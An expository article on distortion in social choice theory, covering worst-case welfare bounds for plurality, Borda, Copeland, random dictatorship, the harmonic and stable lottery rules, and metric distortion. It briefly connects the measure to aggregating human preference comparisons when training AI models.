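# Distortion in Social Choice: Worst-Case Guarantees for Voting Rules and for Training AI on Human Preferences

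## What is distortion, and what does it measure?

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. In this field, the *distortion* of a voting rule measures how much a group can lose because the rule uses only how people rank the options, not how strongly they feel about them. It is the worst-case ratio of how well the best option would serve the group to how well the rule's choice does. A rule with a distortion of 1 always selects the best option, while a distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, another option would have served the group three times as well. The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006, and researchers have since applied it to committee elections, public budgeting and matching problems as well as single-winner elections.

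Developers train language models on pairwise comparisons, in which people say which of two answers they prefer, and those people often disagree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) applied distortion to this setting. They asked how far the trained model's average utility can fall below that of the best model one could train if the users' true utilities were known.

### Why a rule sees only an order

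Most people can say which of two candidates they prefer, but few could give each a reliable numerical value, or utility. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) gives several reasons for asking only for a ranking. Behavioural economists have argued that people find it hard to construct utilities, stating them precisely takes effort, and everyday choices often show the order in which people rank options but not how strongly they prefer one to another. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), notes that people may not even know their own utilities.

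Researchers who study distortion nonetheless assume that the numbers exist. There are n voters and m *alternatives*, which may be candidates, policies or meeting times. Each voter has a *utility* for each alternative, a non-negative number that measures how good it is for her. The sum of everyone's utilities for an alternative is its *social welfare*. Some problems are more naturally described with a *cost*, a number that measures how bad an alternative is for a person, such as her distance from it. The sum of everyone's costs for an alternative is its *social cost*, which the group wants to be low.

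Voters submit only rankings, not their utilities, and the full list of rankings is the *preference profile*. Utilities are *consistent* with a profile if no voter ranks x above y while getting more utility from y. A voter who ranks x above y may strongly prefer x or, because the definition allows equal utilities, be indifferent between the two. Infinitely many sets of utilities are consistent with any one profile.

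A *deterministic rule* takes a profile and selects one winner. A *randomized rule* returns a lottery over the alternatives, and the lottery's score is its expected social welfare or cost. For example, a lottery that gives an alternative with welfare 6 a one-third chance and an alternative with welfare 3 a two-thirds chance has a score of 4.

Most work on utilities adds the *unit-sum* assumption that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as giving everyone an equal pool of points to spread over the alternatives. Without it, a voter who values her favourite at 1 and everything else at 0 would influence the optimum twice as much as a voter who values his favourite at 1/2 and everything else at 0.

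### The definition

Write σ for a preference profile, u for a set of utilities, f(σ) for what the rule f returns, and SW(x, u) for the social welfare of alternative x. The welfare form of distortion is

> distortion(f) = the largest value, over all profiles σ and all u consistent with σ, of
> [ greatest SW(x, u) over all alternatives x ] ÷ SW(f(σ), u)

With costs c and social cost SC the fraction turns over, so that the result is again at least 1:

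> distortion(f) = the largest value, over all profiles σ and all c consistent with σ, of
> SC(f(σ), c) ÷ [ least SC(x, c) over all alternatives x ]

(Strictly, "largest value" should read "supremum", since a ratio can grow without ever reaching its limit.)

*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) separates the two worst cases in each formula. The first is over utilities. On a given profile, the distortion of the rule's choice is the highest ratio of the optimal welfare to the welfare of that choice, across all utilities consistent with the profile. The second is over profiles. The distortion of the rule is the highest of these ratios across all possible profiles. A rule with distortion α therefore always achieves at least 1/α of the greatest possible welfare, whatever the voters' utilities are.

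Gölz and colleagues call this a "competitive ratio", a computer science term for comparing a method with an optimum that has information the method lacks. Here the optimum is chosen using the hidden numbers. No rule that uses only rankings can match it in every case, so a distortion above 1 doesn't prove that a rule is badly designed. Some of the loss comes from the missing information and would occur under any such rule. To work out how much of the loss a better rule could avoid, we need to know the lowest distortion any such rule can achieve, and much of the theory is about finding that number.

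The welfare and cost forms of distortion do not translate into each other, because a ratio depends on where zero lies. If one alternative has an average utility of 0.99 and the chosen one has 0.90, the welfare ratio is 1.1. If we instead measure cost as the shortfall from a utility of 1, the averages become 0.01 and 0.10, and the ratio is 10. A distortion of 3 for utilities is therefore a different guarantee from a distortion of 3 for costs.

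### Two alternatives and an even split

Some loss is unavoidable even in the simplest case. Anshelevich and colleagues consider two alternatives, a and b, with half of the n voters preferring a and half preferring b. The rankings don't favor either alternative, so let the rule choose a. Suppose the voters who prefer a are nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each alternative, while the others strongly prefer b, with utility 1 for b and 0 for a.

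- Welfare of a: n/2 voters × 1/2 + n/2 voters × 0 = n/4.
- Welfare of b: n/2 voters × 1/2 + n/2 voters × 1 = 3n/4.

The group gets a third of the utility it could have had. Choosing b would not improve the worst case, because the mirror image of these utilities fits the same rankings and makes b the worse choice by the same factor.

Under the unit-sum assumption, the ratio here cannot exceed 3. Each of the n/2 voters who prefer a has a utility of at least 1/2 for it, so the welfare of a is at least n/4. Because all utilities together add up to n, the welfare of b is at most 3n/4. The same bound holds for every majority vote between two alternatives, because a majority winner has at least n/2 supporters. Tossing a fair coin does better on the even split. Each voter's expected utility is exactly 1/2, so the lottery's expected welfare is n/2 and the ratio cannot exceed (3n/4) ÷ (n/2) = 1.5.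 This is why researchers study randomized rules so much.

In the damaging utilities in this example, half the voters split their utility equally between the two alternatives, and half give all of it to their favourite. Ebadian and colleagues prove that under the unit-sum assumption, for any profile and any lottery, some worst-case utilities have a similar form. Each voter values her top r alternatives at 1/r each and the rest at 0, where r may differ from voter to voter.

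The argument rests on linearity. If a lottery has distortion d on a profile, then a rival's welfare minus d times the lottery's expected welfare is at most zero, and equals zero in the worst case. This difference is a sum over voters, so one can maximise each voter's term separately. Every unit-sum utility function that fits a given ranking is a weighted average of the m all-or-nothing functions just described. Because each voter's term is linear in that voter's utilities, its value at such an average is never larger than its largest value among those m functions. The search for the worst case therefore needs to consider only m utility functions per voter, rather than a continuum.

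That makes small cases easy to do by hand. Shah's (2022) conference tutorial, *Distortion in Social Choice & Beyond*, uses three voters with the rankings a, b, c; then b, a, c; and then a, c, b. If the rule picks a, the worst case is that the two voters who rank a first value each alternative at 1/3, while the remaining voter gives everything to b. The welfare of b is then 1/3 + 1 + 1/3 = 5/3, that of a is 2/3, and the distortion of choosing a is 5/2. By the same method, choosing b has a distortion of 7. Choosing c has an infinite distortion, because nobody ranks c first and its welfare may be zero. The best deterministic choice on this profile is therefore a.

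### Plurality, Borda, Copeland and random dictatorship

A few voting rules recur throughout the literature, and one profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* entry is enough to tell them apart. In it, 21 voters rank four alternatives: 3 voters rank them A, B, C, D; 5 rank them A, C, B, D; 7 rank them B, D, C, A; and 6 rank them C, B, D, A.

| Alternative | First places | Borda points | Pairwise contests won | Chance under random dictatorship |
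|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 24 | 0 | 8/21 |
| B | 7 | 44 | 2 | 7/21 |
| C | 6 | 38 | 3 | 6/21 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

*Plurality* elects the alternative that most voters rank first, here A with 8 votes.

*Borda* gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival, and elects the alternative with the most points. Here B wins with 44. The 21 voters each compare an alternative with its three rivals, which makes 63 comparisons, so B wins 44/63 of its comparisons, or about 70%. This average win rate is the normalised *Borda score*, and ranking alternatives by it gives the same winner.

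*Copeland* compares every two alternatives by majority vote and elects the one that wins the most comparisons, breaking ties by a fixed rule. C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, so Copeland elects C.

*Random dictatorship* draws one voter at random and elects her favourite. A wins with probability 8/21, B with 7/21 and C with 6/21.

A *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century theorist, is an alternative that beats every other in majority contests, and a *Condorcet loser* is one that loses to every other. In the profile above, C is the Condorcet winner, and A, the plurality winner, is the Condorcet loser because 13 of the 21 voters rank it last. Some profiles have neither. For example, if three voters submit the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one. When a Condorcet winner exists, Copeland elects it, because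 no other alternative can win as many contests.

The three deterministic rules elect three different alternatives from the same ballots, and according to the encyclopedia, the dispute between Borda's winner and Condorcet's remains open. Distortion gives another way to compare the alternatives. Calculated by hand with unit-sum utilities and the all-or-nothing worst case, the distortion on this profile is about 5.9 for choosing B, 6 for A, about 6.7 for C and infinite for D.

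Surprisingly, A, the Condorcet loser, comes out slightly ahead of C, the Condorcet winner, because A has more first places. A voter who ranks an alternative first must give it a utility of at least 1/4, but any other voter may give it nothing. A's eight first places therefore guarantee it a welfare of 2, while B can reach 12 in the worst case, with 2 from those same eight voters, 7 from the voters who rank B first, and 3 from those who rank it second behind C. C's six first places guarantee it only 1.5, while B can reach 10. Random dictatorship has a distortion of about 2.1 on the same profile because it gives each of the three plausible optima a substantial chance of being chosen.

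### Axioms and ratios

Social choice theorists have traditionally judged rules by *axioms*, properties a good rule should have. *Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. *Weak monotonicity* requires that a winner still win if some voters move it up in their rankings. As Shah notes, axioms are qualitative, in that a rule either satisfies one or does not. Impossibility theorems show that no rule can satisfy certain combinations of axioms, but not which axiom to give up. Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed instead to treat a vote as an attempt to maximise social welfare with incomplete information, and to measure how badly the attempt can fail as a number, which allows any two rules to be compared.

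Rules that do well on axioms can do badly on distortion. Suppose three voters rank four alternatives a, b, c, d; c, b, d, a; and d, b, a, c. Everyone ranks b second. It gets 6 Borda points and the others get 4 each, it beats each of them by two votes to one, and it is the only alternative that nobody ranks last. Borda, Copeland and *veto*, the rule that picks the alternative with the fewest last places, therefore all elect b. Yet if every voter cares only about her favourite, b has welfare 0 and each of the others has welfare 1, so the ratio of the best welfare to b's is infinite. Plurality avoids this particular problem because it never elects an alternative that nobody ranks first.

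Procaccia and Rosenschein had already shown that Borda and veto have unbounded distortion, as *Optimal Voting* (2026) recounts. They got around such results with a restrictive assumption, which according to Boutilier and colleagues was that a voter's utilities equal her Borda points. Later work kept utilities general and used lotteries instead.

The example could discredit either Borda and Copeland or the measure itself. If each voter has utility 1/2 for each of her top two alternatives, then b has a welfare of 3/2 and every other alternative has 1/2, so b was the right choice by a factor of three. Most people looking at those ballots would probably call b a sensible compromise. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, describe a longstanding tension. Under the unit-sum assumption, plurality has finite distortion even though it discards everything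 below first place, while Copeland and Borda, which they regard as normatively better, do not. They think such counterintuitive results have limited the influence of distortion on the design of real voting systems.

The approach also relies on premises that the axiomatic approach does not need. Boutilier and colleagues name three: people have cardinal utilities, these utilities can be compared between people, and the goal is to maximise their sum. They do not claim that these premises hold in every setting. Comparability between people is the hardest to defend. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theory provides a way to recover one person's utilities, roughly, from her choices among gambles, but it offers little basis for saying that a unit of utility means the same for her as for her neighbour.

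## How large is distortion when utilities are unrestricted?

In an even split between two alternatives, choosing either one gives a distortion of at most 3, but only because each voter's utilities add up to 1. Without that assumption, the voters who prefer b could value it at K instead of 1. The welfare of a would still be n/4, but the welfare of b would rise to n/4 + Kn/2. If the rule picks a, the ratio is then 1 + 2K, which has no upper limit. The same problem arises when the vote is lopsided. If 99 voters value a at 1 and b at 0, and one voter values b at a million, electing a yields a welfare of 99, while electing b would yield at least a million. Every deterministic rule therefore has infinite distortion when utilities have no fixed scale, a result that *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) credits to Procaccia and Rosenschein.

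A lottery does better, even if it ignores the votes. Drawing one of the m alternatives uniformly at random picks the best one with probability 1/m, so the distortion is at most m. No rule can improve on this. Suppose m voters all have different favourites. Some alternative gets a probability of at most 1/m, and the one voter who ranks it first may be the only person who cares about the outcome, so the ratio is at least m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, call this case degenerate because rankings give very little information about welfare unless utilities are restricted.

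### Three ways to fix the scale

The unit-sum assumption is the usual remedy, and researchers call the resulting measure *utilitarian distortion*. Two other assumptions are also common. Under *unit-range* utilities, each voter's favourite alternative has a value of 1 and the others have values between 0 and 1. Some versions also require the least-liked alternative to have a value of 0. Under *approval* utilities, each voter values every alternative at either 0 or 1, with at least one at 1.

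These assumptions differ in how they treat a voter with broad tastes. Suppose she likes five alternatives equally and the rest not at all. Under unit-sum she values each of the five at 1/5, while under the other two assumptions she values each at 1. A voter who likes only one alternative values it at 1 under all three.

Asking for rankings can make sense even when utilities are only 0 or 1. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues give the example of a project leader who ranks proposed budgets by how much money each gives her project. Her utility depends only on whether the money is enough to complete it, and she may not know the required amount when she votes.

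The bounds below are for unit-sum utilities unless stated otherwise.

### Plurality and the m² bound

Plurality elects the alternative with the most first places. Since m alternatives share n first places, the winner has at least n/m of them. A voter's utility for her favourite is at least her average utility, 1/m, so the winner's supporters alone give it a welfare of at least n/m². No alternative has welfare above n, so the distortion of plurality is at most m².

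A formula from Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, gives the exact distortion of choosing any alternative w on any profile:

> distortion of choosing w = 1 + m × S ÷ F

Here F is the number of voters who rank w first. Each rival x has a total, which is the sum of 1/(position of x) over the voters who prefer x to w, and S is the largest of these totals.

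To derive the formula, fix w and x and choose the most damaging utilities for each voter:

- A voter who ranks w first must value it at 1/m or more. The worst case is that she values everything at exactly 1/m.
- A voter who prefers x to w may value w at 0. She values x most highly if she splits her utility equally among the alternatives from her favourite down to x, which gives x a value of 1/(position of x).
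- A voter who prefers w to x but ranks something else first may give everything to her favourite and nothing to w or x.

The welfare of w is then F/m and that of x is F/m + S. Dividing the second by the first gives the formula. For A in the earlier 21-voter profile, F is 8 and S is 10, so the ratio is 1 + 4 × 10/8 = 6, as before.

The formula also gives the exact distortion of plurality. The F voters who rank the winner first contribute nothing to S. At most F voters rank any given rival first, and each of them contributes 1. Each remaining voter contributes at most 1/2, so S is at most F + (n − 2F)/2 = n/2. Since F is at least n/m, the distortion is at most 1 + m²/2. Plurality reaches this bound when all the alternatives tie for first places and every voter who ranks neither the winner nor the rival first ranks the rival second. With two alternatives, the bound is the familiar 3.

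No other deterministic rule can do much better than plurality. As *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) recounts, Caragiannis and Procaccia proved that plurality's distortion is of order m², meaning that it is proportional to m² up to a constant factor, and Caragiannis and colleagues later proved that no deterministic rule can achieve a better order. Anshelevich and colleagues give a compact version of the profile used to prove this lower bound.

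Suppose a deterministic rule must elect one of 100 alternatives from the rankings of 98 voters. Each voter ranks a different alternative first, which leaves two alternatives, y and z, that nobody ranks first. Of the voters, 49 rank y second and the other 49 rank z second. Each voter's ranking from third place down can be in any order.

1. If it elects y or z, suppose every voter cares only about her favourite. The winner has a welfare of 0 and the ratio is infinite.
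2. If it elects one of the favourites, call it a, and suppose its supporter ranks y second. (If she ranks z second, swap the two names.) Let her be indifferent, so that she values all 100 alternatives at 1/100.
3. Let the 49 voters who rank z second each value their favourite and z at 1/2.
4. Let everyone else give all their utility to their favourite.

The welfare of a is 1/100 and the welfare of z is 49/2 + 1/100 = 24.51, so the ratio is 2,451. For any even m, the same construction gives a ratio of 1 + m(m − 2)/4, which is about half the distortion of plurality when m is large. So any other deterministic rule can reduce plurality's worst case by at most a factor of about two.

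Both kinds of alternative are risky for the rule to choose. An alternative like z may be an excellent compromise or worthless to everyone, and the rankings are the same in either case.

### Why Borda has unbounded distortion

The formula has F in the denominator, so electing an alternative that nobody ranks first always gives infinite distortion. In the earlier example, Borda elected an alternative that all three voters ranked second, so its distortion was infinite.

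Distortion can be arbitrarily large even when some voters rank the winner first, so the problem is not merely an artefact of dividing by zero. Suppose 1,000 voters rank four alternatives a, b, c, d, another 1,000 rank them d, b, c, a, and one additional voter ranks b first. Borda elects b. In the worst case, the additional voter values every alternative at 1/4, each voter in the first group gives all their utility to a, and each voter in the second gives all theirs to d. The welfare of b is then 1/4 and that of a is 1,000 + 1/4, a ratio of 4,001. Even with only four alternatives, the distortion grows without limit as the two groups grow.

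The problem is that Borda can award points to an alternative that gives the voter no utility. With four alternatives, a second place earns two-thirds as many points as a first place, but under the unit-sum assumption a voter's second choice may be worth anything from 0 to 1/2. Only a first place guarantees positive utility, and plurality counts only first places.

### What any lottery must lose

Randomization reduces distortion from order m² to order √m. Boutilier and colleagues proved that no randomized rule can achieve a lower order, and the proof needs only one profile.

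Suppose √m of the m alternatives are each ranked first by n/√m voters. Any lottery the rule returns gives at least one of these alternatives, x, a probability of at most 1/√m. Suppose also that the voters who rank x first give it all their utility, and that every other voter values each of the m alternatives at 1/m.

With 100 alternatives and 100 voters, ten alternatives have ten supporters each, and the lottery picks x with probability at most 1/10. The ten supporters of x give it welfare 10, and the other 90 voters add 0.9, for a total of 10.9. Every other alternative has welfare 0.9. The lottery's expected welfare is at most 1/10 × 10.9 + 9/10 × 0.9 = 1.9, so its distortion is at least 10.9/1.9, or about 5.7. The same calculation for general m gives more than √m/2.

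The rankings don't show which group cares, so the rule has to divide the probability among √m plausible candidates. With that information, it would give all the probability to that group's favourite.

### The harmonic rule

Boutilier and colleagues also proposed a simple rule that comes close to this limit. Each voter gives 1 point to her favourite, 1/2 to her second choice, 1/3 to her third, and so on. An alternative's total is its *harmonic score*. With probability 1/2, the rule picks an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, it picks one with probability proportional to its harmonic score.

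Each half of the rule handles a different bad case. Let x be the best alternative, with welfare W and harmonic score h, and let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which grows like the logarithm of m.

When the rule picks an alternative uniformly at random, each voter's expected utility is 1/m. The rule does this half the time, which contributes n/(2m) to the expected welfare. The group is therefore guaranteed at least this much expected welfare, which helps when W is small.

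The other half gives a useful bound when W is large. A voter who ranks x in position k values it at no more than 1/k, because the k − 1 alternatives above it are worth at least as much to her. Summing over voters, W is at most h. The harmonic scores of all alternatives sum to nH, so this half picks x with probability h/(nH), which is at least W/(nH). It therefore contributes at least W²/(2nH) to the expected welfare.

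The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so these two contributions give an expected welfare of at least W/√(mH). The distortion is therefore at most √(mH). Caragiannis and colleagues state a bound twice as large, but both bounds are of order √(m log m).

The harmonic rule is also *strategyproof*, meaning that no voter can raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking. According to Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, earlier work by Bhaskar and others showed that every strategyproof rule has distortion of at least order √(m log m). Any rule with distortion of a lower order must therefore sometimes let a voter gain by misreporting.

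The guarantee weakens under unit-range utilities. A voter may then value her tenth choice at 1 rather than at most 1/10, so the harmonic score is no longer an upper limit on welfare. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues show that the harmonic rule's distortion rises to about m^(2/3), times a small logarithmic factor. Most of this increase is unavoidable for a strategyproof rule, since every such rule has a distortion of at least order m^(2/3) for these utilities.

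### Stable lotteries

For a decade, a gap remained between the lower bound and the best known rule's distortion. Boutilier and colleagues had designed a more intricate rule with distortion of order √m × log* m, where log* m is the number of times one must take the logarithm of m before the result is 1 or less. Because log* m grows so slowly, the gap mattered mainly in theory. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues closed it with a more natural rule built from a method for electing committees.

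A committee of k alternatives is *stable* if, for every alternative outside it, fewer than n/k voters prefer that alternative to all the committee's members. The threshold reflects the idea that a group of n/k voters deserves one of the k seats. Some profiles have no stable committee, but every profile has a *stable lottery*, a random choice of committee such that, for every alternative, the expected number of voters who prefer it to all the committee's members is below n/k.

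Cheng and colleagues proved this in 2020 by treating the problem as a game. One player chooses a lottery over committees. The other chooses an alternative x to maximise the expected number of voters who prefer x to every committee member. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game doesn't depend on who moves first, so we can assume the opponent reveals a lottery over alternatives first. The committee player then draws k members independently from that lottery. For any voter, x and the k members are k + 1 independent draws from the same lottery, so by symmetry the chance that x is her strict favourite is at most 1/(k + 1). Summing over all n voters gives an expected number of at most n/(k + 1), which is below n/k.

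The *stable lottery rule* sets k to √m. Half the time it draws a committee from the stable lottery and picks one of its members at random, and half the time it draws from all the alternatives uniformly. The proof that its distortion is at most 2√m is short:

1. Compare a committee with the best alternative x. If a voter likes some member at least as much as x, her total utility for the committee's members is at least her utility for x. If she prefers x to every member, the shortfall is at most 1, because no utility exceeds 1.
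2. The total welfare of the members is therefore at least W minus the number of voters who prefer x to the whole committee. Stability makes this number less than n/√m on average.
3. Picking one of the √m members at random divides the total by √m, which leaves an expected welfare of at least W/√m − n/m.
4. The uniform draw has an expected welfare of at least n/m, which makes up for the amount subtracted. Averaging the two halves gives at least W/(2√m).

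The proof requires only that no utility exceeds 1 and that each voter's utilities sum to at least 1. Unit-range and approval utilities also meet both conditions, so the same guarantee holds for them as well.

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues also show that no rule can achieve a better order for approval utilities. They need a different profile from the unit-sum one above, because an indifferent voter would now value everything at 1. Each of n voters has a different favourite, and the voters are divided into √n groups, each with a shared second choice. With 100 voters, there are ten groups of ten and 110 alternatives. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten shared second choices a probability of at most 1/10. If that group approves its top two choices and everyone else approves only their favourite, this alternative has a welfare of 10 and every other has at most 1. The lottery's expected welfare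 is then at most 1.9, so the ratio is at least about 5.3. A good lottery must therefore give some weight to alternatives that nobody ranks first, although electing one of them outright is the worst a deterministic rule can do under unit-sum utilities.

### The bounds for 100 alternatives

Statements about order leave out constant factors, which matter in practice. The arguments above give these figures for unit-sum utilities and m = 100:

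| Rule | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Borda | unbounded |
| Plurality | 5,001 |
| Best possible deterministic rule | between 2,451 and 5,001 |
| Uniform random choice | 100 |
| Harmonic rule | at most 22.8 |
| Stable lottery rule | at most 20 |
| Best possible randomized rule | between 5.7 and 20 |

Caragiannis and colleagues give simplified formulas that also cover committee elections but are looser for a single winner. The formulas place the distortion of the best deterministic rule between about 1,618 and 9,901, and that of the best randomized rule between 5 and 45.6.

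By this measure, plurality has a much worse guarantee than ignoring the ballots and drawing a candidate at random. Few people would accept this as a reason to draw the winner at random in an election with 100 candidates. In plurality's worst case for an election of this size, only 1% of voters rank the winner first, and they value all the candidates equally. Every other voter ranks the same rival first or second and values it at 1/2 or more. Lotteries also have modest guarantees. With 100 candidates, the stable lottery rule secures at least 5% of the best possible welfare, and no rule can guarantee more than about 17%.

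The stable lottery rule's advantage over the harmonic rule is also small at this size. Its bound of 2√m is lower than the harmonic rule's √(mH) only when H exceeds 4, which requires at least 31 alternatives.

### Computing the best lottery for a given profile

Once a group has voted, it only needs a guarantee for its own ballots, so it can choose the lottery with the lowest distortion on them. A rule that always returns this lottery is *instance-optimal*. Its distortion on each profile is at most that of the stable lottery rule, so it never exceeds 2√m and is often far lower.

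In the three-voter profile from Shah's tutorial, randomization lowers the best achievable distortion from 5/2 to 17/11, or about 1.55. The rankings were a, b, c; b, a, c; and a, c, b, and the best deterministic choice was a. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues use the same profile as an example, and the best lottery gives a a probability of about 0.59, b about 0.41 and c zero. At these probabilities, the worst case in which a is the best alternative and the worst case in which b is the best are equally bad. Moving probability between a and b would make one of these cases worse.

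Boutilier and colleagues showed that such a lottery can be found with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The number of variables and constraints in their program grows in proportion to n × m². *Computational Aspects of Distortion* reduces this to n × m by considering only the all-or-nothing utilities described earlier, in which a voter values her top r alternatives at 1/r each.

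For a lottery p and a target distortion d, each voter contributes to the case for a rival x the largest value, over all r, of

> (1/r) × ( [1 if x is among her top r, otherwise 0] − d × [probability that p gives to her top r] )

The distortion of p is at most d exactly when these contributions add up to zero or less for every x. This condition multiplies d by the probabilities, and both are unknown. Replacing each product with a single variable, q(a) = d × p(a), makes the condition linear. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the q's add up to d, so the program minimises their sum. Dividing each q by d recovers the lottery.

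The researchers tested both programs on 7,742 real preference profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, with up to 14,081 voters and up to 1,080 alternatives. The median running time was about 52 seconds for the older program and 0.84 seconds for the new one, which solved 99% of the profiles in under a minute. The older program failed to finish within an hour on 20 profiles. The new one took more than an hour on 5 and solved those within an hour and a half. For groups that prefer to keep a familiar rule, the paper also gives a faster method that measures the distortion of any given lottery on a profile without solving a linear program.

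The paper also calculates exact worst cases over all profiles for small numbers of alternatives. It considers lotteries that pick each alternative with probability proportional to its score, where the score depends only on its positions in the rankings. Random dictatorship is one such lottery, with 1 point for first place and 0 for the rest. The table adds the distortion of deterministic plurality, calculated from 1 + m²/2.

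| Rule | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, deterministic | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Lottery by Borda points | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Harmonic rule, with its uniform half | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Lottery by harmonic scores alone | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Best lottery of this type | 1.500 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
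| Lower limit for any lottery | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |

With five alternatives, the best of these lotteries guarantees about 40% of the greatest possible welfare, and no lottery can guarantee more than about 43%. Choosing the alternative with the most Borda points has unbounded distortion, but using the points as lottery weights works reasonably well and beats random dictatorship for three to five alternatives. The uniform half of the harmonic rule, which the proof for large m relies on, lowers the guarantee overall with so few alternatives.

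The paper's figures for deterministic scoring rules need more caution. For four alternatives, it reports a distortion of 8.333 for a rule that awards 0.65, 0.26, 0.09 and 0 points by position, which would beat plurality's 9. But in the earlier profile, where three voters rank a, b, c, d; c, b, d, a; and d, b, a, c, alternative b receives 0.78 points and each of the others 0.74. The rule therefore elects an alternative that nobody ranks first, so its distortion is infinite. The scores reported for five alternatives fail in the same way, because an alternative that every voter ranks second can again win.

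## Why does a metric space give constant bounds?

With unit-sum utilities, the distortion of every deterministic rule grows at least in proportion to m², and the distortion of Copeland and Borda is unbounded. *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) drops the unit-sum assumption and instead measures how bad an alternative is for a voter by the distance between them. Copeland then never elects an alternative whose total distance from the voters is more than five times that of the best one, however many voters and alternatives there are.

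### Voters and alternatives as points

In the metric model, every voter and every alternative is a point in some space. A voter's cost for an alternative is the distance between their two points, and each voter ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest. In an election, the distance might be the number of issues on which a voter and a candidate disagree. When a neighbourhood chooses where to build a library, it might be the distance on a map. The voting rule uses only the rankings, so it can be applied without knowing the positions or what the space looks like.

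The distances must form a *metric*. They are never negative, they are the same in both directions, and they obey the *triangle inequality*, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route:

> d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

Only distances between voters and alternatives count as costs, so it helps to have a version that mentions nothing else. For any two voters i and j and any two alternatives x and y,

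> d(i, x) ≤ d(i, y) + d(j, y) + d(j, x)

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala prove in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* that any non-negative costs satisfying this second inequality come from some metric, so the model requires nothing more of people's costs.

The inequality rules out examples like the one that made distortion infinite when utilities were unrestricted, in which 99 voters mildly prefer a and one voter cares a million times more about b. Suppose the 99 voters each have a cost of 0 for a and 1 for b. If the remaining voter has a cost of 0 for b, her cost for a can be at most 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. Whenever one voter has a low cost for both alternatives, the two must be close together, so no other voter's costs for them can differ by much.

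The metric requirement is a substantial assumption about people. Suppose a town must choose between two routes for a road. Either route would barely affect most residents, but one would destroy a family's home. No metric can represent these harms as distances, so the guarantees below do not apply to this decision.

The assumption restricts how strongly people feel, but not how they rank the alternatives. Any costs between 1 and 3 satisfy the second inequality, because its left side is then at most 3 and its right side is at least 3. Every preference profile therefore fits some metric. The rankings also don't usually identify the best alternative. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl show that any alternative could be the best one unless every voter prefers the same rival to it.

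Unlike unit-sum utilities, metric costs are not scaled for each voter, so one voter's costs may add up to far more than another's. Costs are still comparable between voters, because the model assumes that a unit of distance has the same cost for everyone.

### Why no deterministic rule beats 3

In this example, a and b are one unit apart. Half of the n voters stand midway between them and rank a first, and the other half stand at b. The vote is a tie, and the rule chooses a.

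- Cost of a: n/2 voters × 1/2 + n/2 voters × 1 = 3n/4.
- Cost of b: n/2 voters × 1/2 + n/2 voters × 0 = n/4.

The total distance from the voters to the winner is three times what it needed to be. Choosing b would give no better guarantee, as in the even split with utilities. The voters in the middle are indifferent, but moving them slightly towards a makes them strictly prefer a and keeps the ratio as close to 3 as one likes.

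The tie is not essential either. *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences* (Skowron and Elkind, 2017) uses a version in which a wins by one vote, with 51 voters at the midpoint and 50 at b. Any sensible deterministic rule elects a, whose total distance to the voters is 75.5, while b's is 25.5. The ratio is about 2.96.

### What one comparison guarantees

Most of the upper bounds rest on a single lemma. If k of the n voters prefer W to X, then

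> cost of W ≤ (2n/k − 1) × cost of X

To prove it, let D be the distance between W and X.

1. A voter who prefers W to X is at least as close to W as to X. Her distances to the two add up to at least D, so she is at least D/2 from X. There are k such voters, so X costs at least kD/2 in total.
2. These k voters pay no more for W than for X. By the triangle inequality, each of the other n − k voters pays at most D more. The cost of W therefore exceeds the cost of X by at most (n − k)D.
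3. By the first step, D is at most 2/k times the cost of X. The excess is therefore at most 2(n − k)/k times the cost of X. Adding the cost of X itself gives a factor of 1 + 2(n − k)/k, which equals 2n/k − 1.

The bound is exact when k voters stand midway between W and X and everyone else stands at X. The tie in the previous example is the case where k = n/2.

In a metric space, X can be much better than W for some voters only if X and W are far apart. Then every voter who prefers W must be far from X, so the voters' total distance to X cannot be small.

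If two-thirds of the voters prefer W to X, W's total distance from the voters is at most twice X's. If half prefer W, the factor is 3, and if a tenth do, it is 19. At least half the voters prefer a Condorcet winner to each rival, so its total distance is at most three times that of the best alternative. Majority rule therefore achieves the lowest distortion possible for a deterministic rule when there are only two alternatives.

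The lemma also gives a finite bound for the earlier profile, in which all three voters ranked b second and b's distortion with unit-sum utilities was infinite. Since b beats each rival by two votes to one, its metric distortion is at most 2 × 3/2 − 1 = 2. In a metric space, if a and b were far apart, the two voters who rank b above a would also be far from a.

### Plurality, Borda and veto

At least n/m voters rank the plurality winner first, so at least n/m prefer it to any other candidate. By the lemma, plurality therefore has a distortion of at most 2m − 1.

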